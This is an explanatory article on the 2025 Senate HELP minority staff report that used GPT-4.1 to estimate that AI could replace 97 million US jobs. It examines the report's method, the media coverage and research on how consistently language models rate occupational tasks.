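# The US Senate staff report predicting that AI could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs

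## What the report is and what it claims

On October 6, 2025, Democratic staff of the US Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions (HELP) published a report predicting that artificial intelligence and automation could replace 97 million American jobs within ten years. Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who leads the committee's Democrats, had directed the staff to examine how "artificial labor", their term for machines used as a workforce, could affect workers. They got the 97 million figure by asking GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, to judge which tasks in each occupation machines could take over in that time.

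*The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff, is openly a work of advocacy. The prediction that AI could eliminate 97 million jobs fills only about two of its 25 pages, and the staff use it to show why the laws they propose are urgent. In the rest of the report, they trace wages and profits since 1973, collect statements and layoff figures from large employers, attack the Trump administration's record on labor and AI, and list many laws they want, including a 32-hour week with no loss in pay. They close by writing that Congress and the public "must stand up and fight back".

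### Whose report it is

A minority staff report comes from the staff of a congressional committee's minority party. In October 2025 Republicans held the Senate majority, and Bill Cassidy of Louisiana chaired HELP. Sanders released the report as ranking member, the committee's senior minority member. The committee did not vote on the report. That same week, it held a hearing on the risks of AI and its benefits for patients, workers and children. The CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, described the hearing and Sanders's report as separate events.

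Some of the coverage blurred who produced the report. On the day of release, Rowe (2025), in *AI Could Eliminate 100 Million US Jobs Within a Decade* on the technology site Tech.co, called it "a new government report", which most people would take to mean a finding by a federal agency. No agency had a hand in the prediction, and the administration then in office is one of the report's main targets. The headlines of The Hill's *Almost 100M jobs could be lost to AI, automation* and FOX 29's *Senate report warns AI could eliminate 100M American jobs in next decade* used the label "Senate report", which is more accurate but still credits the whole chamber with the work of one side's staff. Axios, which had the story first, used the most accurate label in *AI could erase 100 million U.S. jobs, Senate Dem report finds*. Part of the confusion is understandable, because the staff took their lists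 of tasks and their employment counts from the federal government, but they used a commercial language model to judge what machines will be able to do.

The label matters because official documents go through checks that this one did not. A committee report, in the strict sense, is a document that a committee files with the full Senate, usually to explain a bill it has voted to send there. Senators who disagree can attach their own views. The Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress budget and economic forecasts, is nonpartisan and makes no policy recommendations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs, makes recommendations, but it follows published auditing standards and normally lets the agency under review comment on a draft.

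The closest official counterpart to Sanders's number is a projection by the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the US government's official employment figures. Its economists regularly project employment ten years ahead for hundreds of occupations, publish their method, and later compare old projections with what happened. Minority staff don't have to do any of this when they write a report. The 97 million figure may still be a good estimate, but readers can judge it only by its method.

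### The headline figures

The staff round their total up to "nearly 100 million" in the title and in most of the text. They give results for 20 occupations, eight of which appear here.

| Occupation | Share of the occupation's jobs | Jobs replaced over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 89% | 3,310,372 |
| Customer service representatives | 83% | 2,462,167 |
| Teaching assistants (except special education) | 65% | 896,576 |
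| Accountants and auditors | 64% | 992,214 |
| Software developers | 54% | 920,265 |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 47% | 1,031,940 |
| Registered nurses | 40% | 1,309,563 |
| Personal care aides | 25% | 973,098 |

The last digits mean nothing. They are what comes out when one multiplies a percentage by a headcount.

The HELP minority staff chose the 20 occupations on their list by the number of jobs replaced, so very large occupations appear even at modest percentages, which is why personal care aides are included at 25% and nurses rank twelfth at 40%. FOX 29 wrongly told its audience that the analysis had examined "20 major workforce sectors"; it covered 774 occupations. The 20 listed account for about 32 million jobs, a third of the total. The other 65 million or so are in more than 700 occupations for which the staff print no figures, so readers cannot check most of the headline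 number from the document.

### Tasks, jobs and losses

Within two pages, the staff describe jobs as "replaced" or "lost" and employees as "displaced", apparently meaning the same thing each time. Economists distinguish several ideas here, and most of the dispute over the 97 million figure is about those distinctions.

The US Department of Labor sponsors a database called O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, which describes the tasks that make up each occupation. One task for a registered nurse, for example, is recording a patient's vital signs. The HELP minority staff took 15,638 tasks from the database, about 20 per occupation, and GPT-4.1 rated them.

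The ratings concern tasks but the headlines are about jobs, and critics questioned the inference from one to the other. Pethokoukis (2025), in *Bernie Sanders' misguided AI jobs panic*, objected that a job is a bundle of tasks and that automating one of them does not eliminate the job. As he read the method, if machines could do 60 to 70% of an occupation's tasks, the staff assumed that 60 to 70% of its workers would go, though he found the description fuzzy and allowed that he might have this wrong. Sullivan (2025), in *The US could lose 100 million jobs in the next 10 years*, made the same point with the example that a task taking up 10% of a worker's time might resist automation and save the job. Sullivan, who writes for the business magazine Fast Company, thought Sanders was right to sound the alarm and doubted only the number. The following summer, Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better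 data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) described experts who expected AI to change people's tasks more than to cause mass unemployment, and two senators, one from each party, who wanted better data to find out.

Exposure is the degree to which AI could do or speed up an occupation's tasks. A bookkeeper who spends the day matching invoices to payments is highly exposed, even if the employer never buys software to do it. According to *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, the first generation of exposure research combined O*NET's task descriptions with expert assessments to identify which occupations AI could affect. Data on where people actually use AI came later. An exposure score is not a forecast of job loss, though the two are often presented together. The staff cite a finding by OpenAI researchers that language models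 could affect more than half the tasks in 46% of jobs. That finding measures exposure, but it appears in the same passage as a Goldman Sachs prediction about jobs lost to automation.

AI can automate tasks or augment the people who do them. Automation means a machine does a task in place of a person, as when a camera at a toll gate reads license plates instead of an attendant collecting tolls. Augmentation means a machine helps a person do a task better or faster, as a spreadsheet helps an accountant. The HELP minority staff use "automation" more narrowly, for technology that performs repetitive or mechanical work, such as factory robots, and they name AI separately. They hardly mention augmentation. The clearest instance is a union agreement that commits ZeniMax, a video game company owned by Microsoft, to uses of AI that "augment human ingenuity and capacities".

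The last two terms, displacement and net employment change, affect the headline number most. Displacement is the loss of existing jobs because machines take over their tasks, without counting new jobs. Net employment change is jobs created minus jobs lost over a period. Suppose a supermarket installs self-checkout machines and lets eight cashiers go, then hires three people to pack online orders. Displacement is eight, and the net change is a loss of five.

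The 97 million figure covers only jobs that could be displaced, without subtracting any new jobs that might appear. The staff do not estimate how many new jobs there might be, but they give reasons to think these might not make up for the losses. They argue that a laid-off factory worker cannot learn to code if machines do the coding as well, and they cite research finding that automation removed more jobs than it created between 1987 and 2016.

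A week after the report's publication, GlobeSt (2025), a commercial real estate news service, compared 100 million lost jobs with a US workforce of 163.4 million and concluded that unemployment could climb to over 61%. That follows only if none of the displaced workers finds other work, and the staff made no such projection. The only unemployment forecast in their report is a quotation from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who spoke of 10 to 20% within one to five years.

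Pethokoukis pointed out that the US economy eliminates nearly 2 million jobs every month and typically creates more. At that rate, about 240 million jobs would disappear in a decade anyway, well over twice the staff's figure. The comparison is useful but a little unfair to the staff, because much of that ordinary turnover is one firm shrinking while another hires for similar work. The staff mean work that people would stop doing altogether.

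Surveys can measure both job losses and job gains from AI. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reported on a nationally representative poll of 1,250 employed adults. The headline put job loss at about 3% of workers, while 6% had landed roles that AI created and 9% had won promotions linked to AI between 2023 and 2026. Subtracting the losses from the gains would not reliably show a net gain, because a poll of employed people misses anyone who lost a job and has not found another.

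### The caveats and what became of them

The HELP minority staff wrote in the summary, and again directly under the results, that "the reality is no one knows exactly what will happen." In both places they added that the analysis "reflects all the inherent limitations of ChatGPT" and described the result as "one potential future", in which companies choose to push ahead aggressively with artificial labor. Read literally, that makes the 97 million figure a scenario that depends on companies' choices. The staff gave no probability or range for it.

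Sanders's own publicity began dropping these qualifications on the first day. His office's press release, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers*, mentioned the "ChatGPT-based model" but left out the uncertainty and changed the estimate to "up to 97 million". Sanders's Fox News article from the same day, *AI must benefit everyone, not just a handful of billionaires*, left out ChatGPT as well. He listed the percentages for nurses, truck drivers, accountants, teaching assistants and fast food workers as the findings of a report he had released, and added that "I am afraid it may be an underestimate." Sanders and his office thus presented the same number as both a maximum and a possible minimum, though the staff had offered it as neither.

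The press reported ChatGPT's part in the work more often than the staff's doubts about it. Axios called the work a "ChatGPT-based analysis" near the top of its story, and The Hill explained that Democratic staffers had put the question to the chatbot. Fore (2025), in *100 million jobs could be wiped out from the U.S. alone*, a long article for Fortune, mentioned ChatGPT's role only near the end, as a sign that Sanders could see the technology's uses. Rowe did not mention it. Of the eight news stories considered here, from the first week or so, only Sullivan's and GlobeSt's quoted the staff on how uncertain the exercise was. Sullivan went further and wrote that ChatGPT was unlikely to have a reliable view of AI's effect on the workforce today, "much less in the next decade".

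Some accounts also made the prediction sound more certain than the staff had. The staff wrote that AI "could" replace jobs, but The Hill reported that more than 3 million fast food and counter workers "will be replaced", and Rowe listed as a key takeaway that 65% of teaching assistants "will lose their jobs". The Daily Beast's headline, *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could Eliminate More Than 100M Jobs*, exceeded the staff's estimate, although the article gave the figure as "nearly 100 million".

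Sanders was still citing the figure in 2026, with no new analysis behind it. On February 25, according to the Congressional Record (2026), he told the Senate that he had released "a well-researched report" finding that nearly 100 million jobs could be lost, and he repeated the percentages for truck drivers, accountants and fast food workers. He mentioned neither ChatGPT nor the caveats. The next day, *Bernie Sanders Targets Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg In Senate Speech* (Gairola, 2026) covered the speech under the subheading "Nearly 100 Million Jobs At Risk". The number dates from October 2025, though a reader who saw only that story could easily take it for a new finding.

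Sanders has not always used the 100 million figure. His draft bill to halt the construction of AI data centers, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), opens with findings that quote Amodei, Elon Musk and the chief executive of Ford on job losses but omit his own staff's estimate. In *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back*, written after he introduced the bill, Sanders mentioned only "millions" of jobs. *Bernie Sanders Warns AI Could 'Eliminate Tens of Millions of Jobs'* (Puri, 2026) reports that he spoke of "tens of millions" at Riverside Church in New York in September 2026. These differences are little sign of a retreat, since the Fox News article of October 2025 also used "tens of millions", a few paragraphs above the 100 million.

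## How the figure of 97 million was calculated

The Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff describe their method in two short paragraphs, and it can be written as a formula. The paragraphs leave out some details, but the staff printed exact job counts, so anyone with the government's employment tables can work backwards to recover some of them.

### From task ratings to a job count

The staff started from O*NET's list of 867 occupations and found detailed tasks for 774 of them. They say in a footnote that they left out some military and creative jobs, but they don't name them. Occupations without tasks to rate add no losses to the total, so in this respect it is an underestimate.

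O*NET classes 11,905 of the 15,638 tasks as core and 3,733 as supplemental. O*NET's *Task Statements* defines a core task as one that at least 67% of the people surveyed say belongs to their job and that has an average importance of at least 3 on a five-point scale. All other tasks are supplemental.

GPT-4.1 then put each task into one of four classes, according to what technology could do within ten years:

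- not automatable
- automatable with a human in the loop, meaning that a person supervises or approves the machine's work
- partially automatable
- fully automatable

"Technology" here includes language models, other kinds of machine learning, "automated machines", and any combination of these, which is why janitors and warehouse laborers rank near the top of the list that the staff made by asking a chatbot. The staff write that they built on previous research, namely the OpenAI exposure study.

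From here on the method is arithmetic. Each class needs a numerical value, and core tasks count twice as much as supplemental ones:

*Score* = (2 × sum of core task values + sum of supplemental task values) ÷ (2 × number of core tasks + number of supplemental tasks)

*Jobs replaced in an occupation* = *f*(score) × number of jobs in 2023

*Total* = jobs replaced, added up over all occupations

The letter *f* stands for the rule that turns an occupation's score into the percentage of its workers who lose their jobs. The 2023 job numbers come from BLS, and the staff matched them to O*NET's occupations using official occupation codes. The staff do not write out the formula. They say only that they weighted core tasks double, combined the ratings into a score, converted the score to a percentage and multiplied that by the number of jobs.

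*Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia*, a critique from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank, says the staff relied on an O*NET "ranking of task complexity" and assumed that the simpler a task is, the more likely AI is to automate it. The staff describe no such step. They took the wording of the tasks from O*NET, along with its division of tasks into core and supplemental by relevance and importance, and left the judgment about automation to GPT-4.1. Its ratings may well follow how simple a task looks, but nobody outside the staff can check that without seeing the ratings. ITIF also objects that ChatGPT has no special knowledge of how many jobs it will replace, and that objection does apply to what the staff did.

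### What the staff did not publish

The report does not include the prompt, so nobody can repeat the exercise or see how the staff explained the four classes. The middle two overlap, so the explanation matters. If software reads scanned invoices and a clerk corrects its mistakes, either class would fit, because the machine does part of the task and there is a human in the loop. It would also help to know whether GPT-4.1 rated each task with or without the name of the occupation, since cleaning equipment in a café is different from cleaning it in an operating room.

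As the staff paraphrase it, the question was only about what machines could do. The staff do not mention asking whether machines would be cheaper than people, whether the law would allow them, or whether customers would accept them.

The report also omits the value of each class and the rule *f*, without which the formula cannot produce a number. It gives no error range and reports no human check of the ratings, such as having accountants rate a sample of accounting tasks. It also does not specify whether GPT-4.1 rated each task once or several times. Another run, or another model, might have produced different ratings.

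An invented occupation with 100,000 workers, six core tasks and four supplemental tasks shows how much the class values matter. Two of the core tasks are not automatable, one is automatable with a human in the loop, two are partially automatable and one is fully automatable. Each class also has one supplemental task. Core tasks count double, so the total weight is 2 × 6 + 4 = 16 units.

If the four classes count 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the core tasks add up to 2⅔, which doubles to 5⅓, and the supplemental tasks add 2, for a score of 7⅓ out of 16, or 46%. If only full automation counts, the core tasks contribute 2 and the supplemental tasks 1, for a score of 3 out of 16, or 19%. The table adds two other defensible choices and assumes that the score converts directly into a share of workers.

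| Not automatable | Human in the loop | Partial | Full | Score | Jobs lost out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 19% | 19,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 34% | 34,000 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 46% | 46,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 69% | 69,000 |

The ratings are the same in every row, so the highest loss is more than three times the lowest purely because the analyst attached different numbers to the classes. The staff do disclose that they gave core tasks double weight, but this hardly matters in this example. Weighting all ten tasks equally would change the 46% to 47%.

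The choice of *f* could matter just as much. If an analyst assumes that employers eliminate a job only when machines can do nearly all of it, a score of 46% could mean no losses.

### Working backwards from the published figures

The staff calculated the number of jobs replaced in each occupation by multiplying its employment by the percentage replaced, so dividing that number by the percentage gives the employment figure they used. They report that 40% of nursing jobs, or 1,309,563, could be replaced, which implies about 3.3 million nurses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the most job growth* lists 3,300,100 for 2023, which is consistent with the staff's description of their employment figures.

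The Bureau of Labor Statistics table covers 11 of the 20 occupations that the staff list. In all 11, the share before rounding is a simple fraction that reproduces the staff's job count exactly. Six of the 11 are shown below. The fractions were calculated from the two sets of figures and do not appear in the staff's document.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2023 | Jobs replaced | Share as a fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
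| Registered nurses | 3,300,100 | 1,309,563 | 25/63 |
| Heavy and tractor-trailer truck drivers | 2,211,300 | 1,031,940 | 7/15 |
| General and operations managers | 3,630,100 | 1,721,971 | 37/78 |
| Fast food and counter workers | 3,734,100 | 3,310,372 | 125/141 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,562,000 | 992,214 | 101/159 |
| Software developers | 1,692,100 | 920,265 | 31/57 |

O*NET lists 21 core tasks and 8 supplemental ones for *Heavy and Tractor-Trailer Truck Drivers*. Counting each core task twice gives 2 × 21 + 8, or 50 units. The staff's share for this occupation is seven fifteenths, or 23⅓ units, which can be a sum of thirds but not of whole numbers, halves or quarters. The same is true of *General and Operations Managers*, which has 9 core and 8 supplemental tasks, or 26 units, of which the staff's share is 12⅓. In 10 of the 11 occupations, the share's denominator is divisible by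 three.

Most likely, the staff gave the four classes the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and *f* left the score unchanged, so a score of 47% became a loss of 47% of the workers. This is an inference, and it fails one check. The core and supplemental tasks in O*NET's list for *Fast Food and Counter Workers* add up to 44 units, but the staff's fraction needs 47. That list also has a task marked as new, so O*NET may have revised it after the staff took their copy. The fractions also don't show which of the two middle classes counted as 1/3 and which as 2/3, but the order in which the staff name them suggests that "human in the loop" was the lower.

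If the inference is right, an occupation would lose at least a third of its workers under the report's method even if every task still needed a human, and might lose two thirds if machines could do only part of each task. Fourteen of the 20 listed occupations, including nurses, truck drivers, accountants and software developers, have percentages below 67%. All 14 could have received those percentages without GPT-4.1 rating any of their tasks as fully automatable.

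The truck drivers' 47%, for instance, is compatible with no fully automatable tasks or with fully automatable tasks worth as many as 23 of the 50 units. If the staff had counted only full automation, the same ratings would have given a loss of between zero and 46% of drivers. The staff could settle the question by releasing the ratings.

The US economy had 167.8 million jobs in 2023, so 97 million is about 58% of them. These figures are for jobs rather than people, and one person can hold more than one job, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2024) explains. On a scale of thirds, the average rating, weighted by employment, therefore fell between the two middle classes and closer to the upper one.

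Working backwards also shows that the staff counted every home health aide and personal care aide twice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a single total for the two groups, 3,961,900 jobs in 2023, while O*NET treats them as separate occupations. The staff applied the home health aides' percentage to the whole total, which gave 1,574,601 jobs replaced, and then applied the personal care aides' percentage to the same total, which gave another 973,098.

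The excess is between about 1 million and 1.6 million jobs, depending on how the workers divide between the two occupations. This is less than 2% of the 97 million, too little to change anyone's view of the figure. But the same excess would have arisen wherever BLS combines occupations that O*NET separates, and the staff did not print the other 754 rows.

### Whether a share of tasks is a share of workers

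The fractions suggest that Pethokoukis was right that the staff converted a percentage of tasks directly into a percentage of workers. He reports that he got the same interpretation from ChatGPT when he uploaded the document and asked for an assessment. The estimate's validity therefore depends on whether the two percentages are interchangeable.

One reason to doubt the figure is that O*NET's task file labels each task as core or supplemental but doesn't record how many hours workers spend on it. A task that fills most of the day therefore counts as much as a core task that takes five minutes.

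Truck driving shows how badly this method can misestimate job losses. Three of the 21 core tasks that O*NET lists for truck drivers are driving tasks: transporting goods, going to weigh stations, and maneuvering into loading positions. They account for 6 of the 50 units, so if machines could fully do only those three tasks, the formula would put job losses at 12%. The estimate would be 88% if machines could do everything except those tasks, even though every truck would still need a driver.

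Weighting core tasks more heavily than supplemental ones does not fix this problem, and it produces some odd results. For truck drivers, the staff's formula counts removing debris from trailers, a core task, twice as much as securing cargo with ropes, chains or covers, a supplemental one. Yet securing cargo has an importance rating of 92 out of 100, higher than any core task, while removing debris has a rating of 69. Securing cargo is presumably classed as supplemental because fewer drivers have to do it.

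Even if the units did measure time, a worker whose employer automates 40% of the day's tasks might spend longer on the other 60%. A teaching assistant who no longer has paperwork would have more time for the children, and the classroom would still need a second adult. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says in its technical notes that new technology can change the mix of tasks in an occupation without changing the demand for workers.

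The best defense of the staff is that employers can regroup the tasks that remain. For example, the staff predict a 76% job loss among bookkeepers. If machines really took over 76% of the hours in an accounts office with 20 bookkeepers, the remaining work would fill fewer than five full-time jobs. The manager would keep five people to do it rather than keep all 20 for a quarter of the day each.

Critics are right that a job is a bundle of tasks, but employers decide which tasks go into each job and can regroup them. Scherer, in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, objects to the staff's use of ChatGPT and does not believe that AI is replacing workers in this way, yet he describes the same basic mechanism, in which a company needs fewer workers when each can do more.

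Regrouping the remaining tasks into fewer jobs works best where many people do similar work in one place and can pass it to each other, as in a call center or a large back office. It works badly where somebody has to be present. A small shop with one cashier on duty cannot cut that position by 59%, the staff's figure for cashiers. Regrouping also requires that machines actually free up the time. If the staff counted a task with a human in the loop as one third gone, they in effect assumed that the machine saves a third of the labor. That could be about right on average, or far off, and they offer no measurements either way.

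The report's table of company statements contains two cases that look like regrouping. In one, United Parcel Service told investors that it had handled the same volume in the last quarter of 2024 as a year earlier with three million fewer hours of work, and credited technology and automation. At 40 hours a week, that is the quarterly work of nearly 5,800 full-time employees. The case shows that a large employer can use automation to reduce hours across its whole workforce, but it doesn't reveal what fraction of tasks was automated, so it cannot confirm that the percentage of tasks automated equals the percentage of jobs eliminated.

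The bank JPMorgan Chase told investors in 2025 that it expected its operations staff to shrink by about 10% over roughly five years while the business grew by more than 25%, so each unit of business would need about 28% less labor. The Senate staff's formula has no term for growth in the amount of work, so it would have given a 28% loss of jobs instead of the 10% the bank expected.

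## Whether language models rate job tasks reliably

The HELP minority staff used only arithmetic to get from GPT-4.1's task ratings to the 97 million figure, so the figure can be no more reliable than the ratings. Other researchers have tested how well language models do similar work, starting with the study the staff adapted.

### The study behind the method

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, measured how exposed US occupations were to large language models. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. For each task, a rater judged whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality of the result. The rater then put the task into one of three classes:

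- not exposed
- directly exposed, if something like ChatGPT would save that much time on its own
- exposed with software, if somebody would first have to build more software around the model

To score an occupation, the researchers usually counted core tasks twice as much as supplemental ones, the same weighting the Senate staff used. Their main measure counts direct exposure fully and exposure with software at half weight.

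The researchers produced one set of ratings themselves, with help from people who had experience reviewing the output of OpenAI's models. An early version of GPT-4 produced the other, using instructions that the researchers had adjusted to bring its answers closer to human ones. The table compares the two sets task by task. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

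| What counts as exposure | Average, human raters | Average, GPT-4 | Agreement | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exposure only | 15% | 14% | 80.8% | 0.22 |
| Direct, plus half credit for software | 31% | 35% | 65.6% | 0.59 |
| Direct, plus full credit for software | 47% | 56% | 82.1% | 0.65 |

The 80.8% agreement in the first row is not far above chance. People and GPT-4 each called only about one task in seven directly exposed, so two raters assigning that many labels at random would agree about 75% of the time. People and GPT-4 identified almost the same number of tasks that a chatbot could speed up, but they often picked different tasks. Their scores for whole occupations were much closer, probably because errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

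Eloundou and colleagues reported that GPT-4's ratings changed with the wording of the rubric, the order of the prompt and the examples in it. They treated neither the human nor the GPT-4 ratings as the truth, and presented the human ones as their main results. Their human raters knew language models well but mostly did not do the jobs they were rating, and the researchers wrote that good ratings would require people who did those jobs or at least knew them in depth. They also warned that if tasks are a poor description of how people work, their analysis "would largely be invalidated". They did not predict when anyone would adopt the technology, and their measure does not distinguish whether it would assist workers or displace them.

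People who reuse the scores often leave out these warnings. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, describes how policy studies kept relying on the 2023 ratings for questions those ratings could not answer on their own, such as which workers need protection.

The Senate staff kept the O\*NET tasks, the double weighting and the use of an OpenAI model as rater, but changed the question. Eloundou and colleagues asked how much time people could save with the language models of 2023 and software built on them. The staff asked about automation by any kind of machine over the next ten years. If a language model halves the time an accountant needs to draft a letter, the task is exposed under the 2023 rubric, even though the accountant still has to do the other half of the work.

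In the 2023 study, exposure was generally higher in better-paid work, and manual work had hardly any. Jobs that need little or no preparation, such as dishwashing, scored an average of 6%, whether people or GPT-4 did the rating. The staff's list has fast food and counter workers at 89%. Both results could be right, since one concerns software and the other includes robots. But the staff cannot use the 2023 study's comparison with human raters to check their own ratings, because no human rater in that study judged whether a machine could fry and serve food by 2035.

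### The same tasks rated by different models

In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (2026), the economists Yin, Vu and Persico repeated the 2023 exercise with three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. They used the same rubric, task descriptions and calculations each time, so only the model doing the rating differed.

The models agreed on just 57 to 73% of task labels, according to Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, a 3.6-fold spread. The gap was wider still for the most exposed jobs. One model put 3% of occupations at high risk and another put 51% there, as Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* reports. (An article by Yin, IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives the 14% and 51% as shares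 of occupations with high exposure, but the working paper describes the 3.6-fold spread as one in average exposure.)

The models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that combine mental and physical work. Claude rated accountants as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them much lower, and the models also disagreed about advertising managers and chief executives. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that the original GPT-4 ratings put economists at 10% exposed, while GPT-5 put them at just over 50% and Claude at 80%. It also reports that Claude rated many kinds of bosses, from chief executives to factory supervisors, as highly exposed, while Gemini rated them very low.

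Several of the largest entries on the Senate staff's list are jobs of these kinds, including general and operations managers, accountants, and registered nurses, who combine record-keeping and clinical judgment with physical care. A different model might have produced quite different percentages for all three.

Yin and colleagues then used the ratings as economists normally do, to test whether employment had changed more in exposed occupations. They used the same employment data each time, so any differences in the results came from the choice of model. The estimates for US counties showed a statistically significant negative effect with one model's ratings and a positive effect that was not statistically significant with another's. Estimates for individual workers differed in size by a factor of up to 2.4.

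GPT-5 rated tasks and jobs as about twice as exposed to AI as GPT-4 had. Yin attributes part of the increase to newer models having information about newer AI abilities, which may make their ratings more accurate. However, the Financial Times notes that the oldest model's ratings came closest to how people actually use AI, which may only mean that use has yet to catch up with what AI can do. Yin and colleagues did not test GPT-4.1, the model the Senate staff used, so their results don't show whether it tends to give higher or lower ratings than other models.

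They also object that the whole approach is circular, because it uses the technology under study to produce the ratings. That doesn't seem reason enough to discard the ratings, since a language model can be right about language models, just as a person can be right about people. But someone does have to check the ratings against evidence from outside the models.

### Agreement on the order, disagreement on the total

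Other researchers have found much closer agreement between models. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink had three models rate nearly 18,000 O\*NET tasks by how feasible it would be to train AI to do them through reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error. Tasks that need a physical body scored zero. For the rest, the models rated eight properties from 1 to 10, such as whether anyone can verify the result and whether a computer can simulate the setting. The models' task scores correlated at 0.87 to 0.90. For whole occupations, the other two models' scores each correlated at 0.97 with the main model's.

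This agreement is strong, and two things likely explain why it is stronger than what Yin and colleagues found. An average of eight marks varies less than a single choice among a few labels. Also, 44% of the tasks scored zero because they were physical, and any two models agreed about 95% of the time on whether a task was physical.

A comparison with the 2023 study suggests that those physical tasks can strongly affect how closely ratings agree. Across all tasks, the new occupation scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the main measure based on GPT-4's ratings. When Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink left out the physical tasks, this fell to 0.38. With the human ratings, it fell from 0.85 to slightly below zero. The two indexes measure different things, so low correlations don't prove that either is wrong. But much of the apparent agreement was that software cannot do physical work such as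 a stonemason's. The Senate staff could not rely on that agreement, because they also asked about robots.

Even these three models differed somewhat on the level of exposure, with average occupation scores of 29.0, 29.3 and 33.1 out of 100. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026) found a far larger gap with British data in *Nine Raters, One Index*. They gave nine models 44 work activities in each of 25 groups of occupations and asked how likely it was that AI would save a competent worker at least a quarter of the time. They weighted the answers by how important workers said each activity was in their jobs.

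The nine models ranked the activities in broadly the same order, with rank correlations between 0.74 and 0.92 for each pair. But the average score ranged from 0.29 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from less than 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model.

Two models can rank occupations identically and still predict different numbers of lost jobs. Suppose one model scores three occupations at 20%, 40% and 60%, and a second scores them at 40%, 60% and 80%. The correlation between their scores is 1, the highest possible value. But if each occupation has a million workers and the score is the share of jobs lost, the first model predicts 1.2 million lost jobs and the second 1.8 million.

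Studies that compare more exposed occupations with less exposed ones depend mainly on ranking the occupations correctly, but the Senate staff's total depends on how high the scores are. If the scores converted directly into job losses, as the published figures suggest, raising every score by ten percentage points would add as many as 17 million lost jobs to the total without changing the ranking. GPT-4.1's scores could therefore correctly rank bookkeepers as more at risk than nurses and still produce a total that is wrong by tens of millions of jobs.

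The highest average in the British study was about 1.6 times the lowest. If several models' estimates of job losses had that spread, and GPT-4.1's 97 million were the highest, the lowest would be about 61 million. With the 3.6-fold spread that Yin and colleagues found, the lowest would be about 27 million. If GPT-4.1's estimate were instead the lowest, the others would be above 97 million. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has published the results of putting the staff's question to several models.

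The wording of the prompt also affects how high the ratings are. When Henseke and colleagues raised the minimum time saving a model should count from a quarter to a half, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, though the ranking of jobs hardly changed. The wording of the Senate staff's unpublished prompt could therefore have changed their total a great deal.

### Better ways to use the ratings

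The simplest repair is to ask several models and report the whole range. Henseke and colleagues write a model's rating of a task as the sum of four parts, shown here with plainer symbols:

*Rating* = *T* + *b* + *m* + *e*

*T* is the true exposure, *b* is an error that all models share, *m* is a tendency of the particular model, such as giving high ratings, and *e* is random error on that task. Averaging many models reduces *m* and *e*. In the British panel, averaging raised the reliability of the ranking from 0.75 for one model to 0.96 for nine, where 1 is perfect.

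Repeating the question to a single model improves reliability much less, because it doesn't change *m*. The two models that Henseke and colleagues ran five times nearly reproduced their own rankings, with reliabilities of 0.96 and 0.89. Between different versions of Google's models, reliability fell to 0.75, about the same as between models from different companies. So even if the Senate staff ran GPT-4.1 several times and got similar answers, that would be little evidence of how another model would have answered.

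Using a panel of language models cannot remove an error they all share. The models have learned from much of the same writing about which jobs AI will take, and they may all repeat any mistakes in it. In *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026), ratings from GPT-4 and GPT-5 each had a correlation of 0.96 with a corrected score that combined several sources, while a measure based on the text of patents had a correlation of only 0.07. These correlations don't establish whether patents are a poor guide to AI exposure or the models share an error.

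Another way to make the ratings more reliable is to give models evidence before they answer. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, gave models news reports, research abstracts and facts about working conditions for each of 18,796 occupation-task pairs. Changing only the setting that controls randomness in a model's answers changed more than 20% of the labels without that material, but less than 1.6% with it.

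That is a large gain in consistency, but consistent labels can still be wrong. The researchers therefore took 200 cases in which the evidence had changed the label and asked five people to choose between the old label and the new one. The majority preferred the label based on evidence in 70% of cases. The five did not see the models' reasoning, but they were all authors or members of the research group and agreed with one another only moderately. News about AI can also be promotional, and it covers some occupations less than others.

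*Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), by the same three researchers, extends this work into an open index that others can rerun. It uses seven models whose weights anyone can download. Giving the models evidence mostly lowered the overall level of exposure and did little to improve the ranking. Before any adjustment to match how people use Claude, the evidence reduced the number of US workers in occupations with scores above 0.5 from 69.0 million to 39.0 million.

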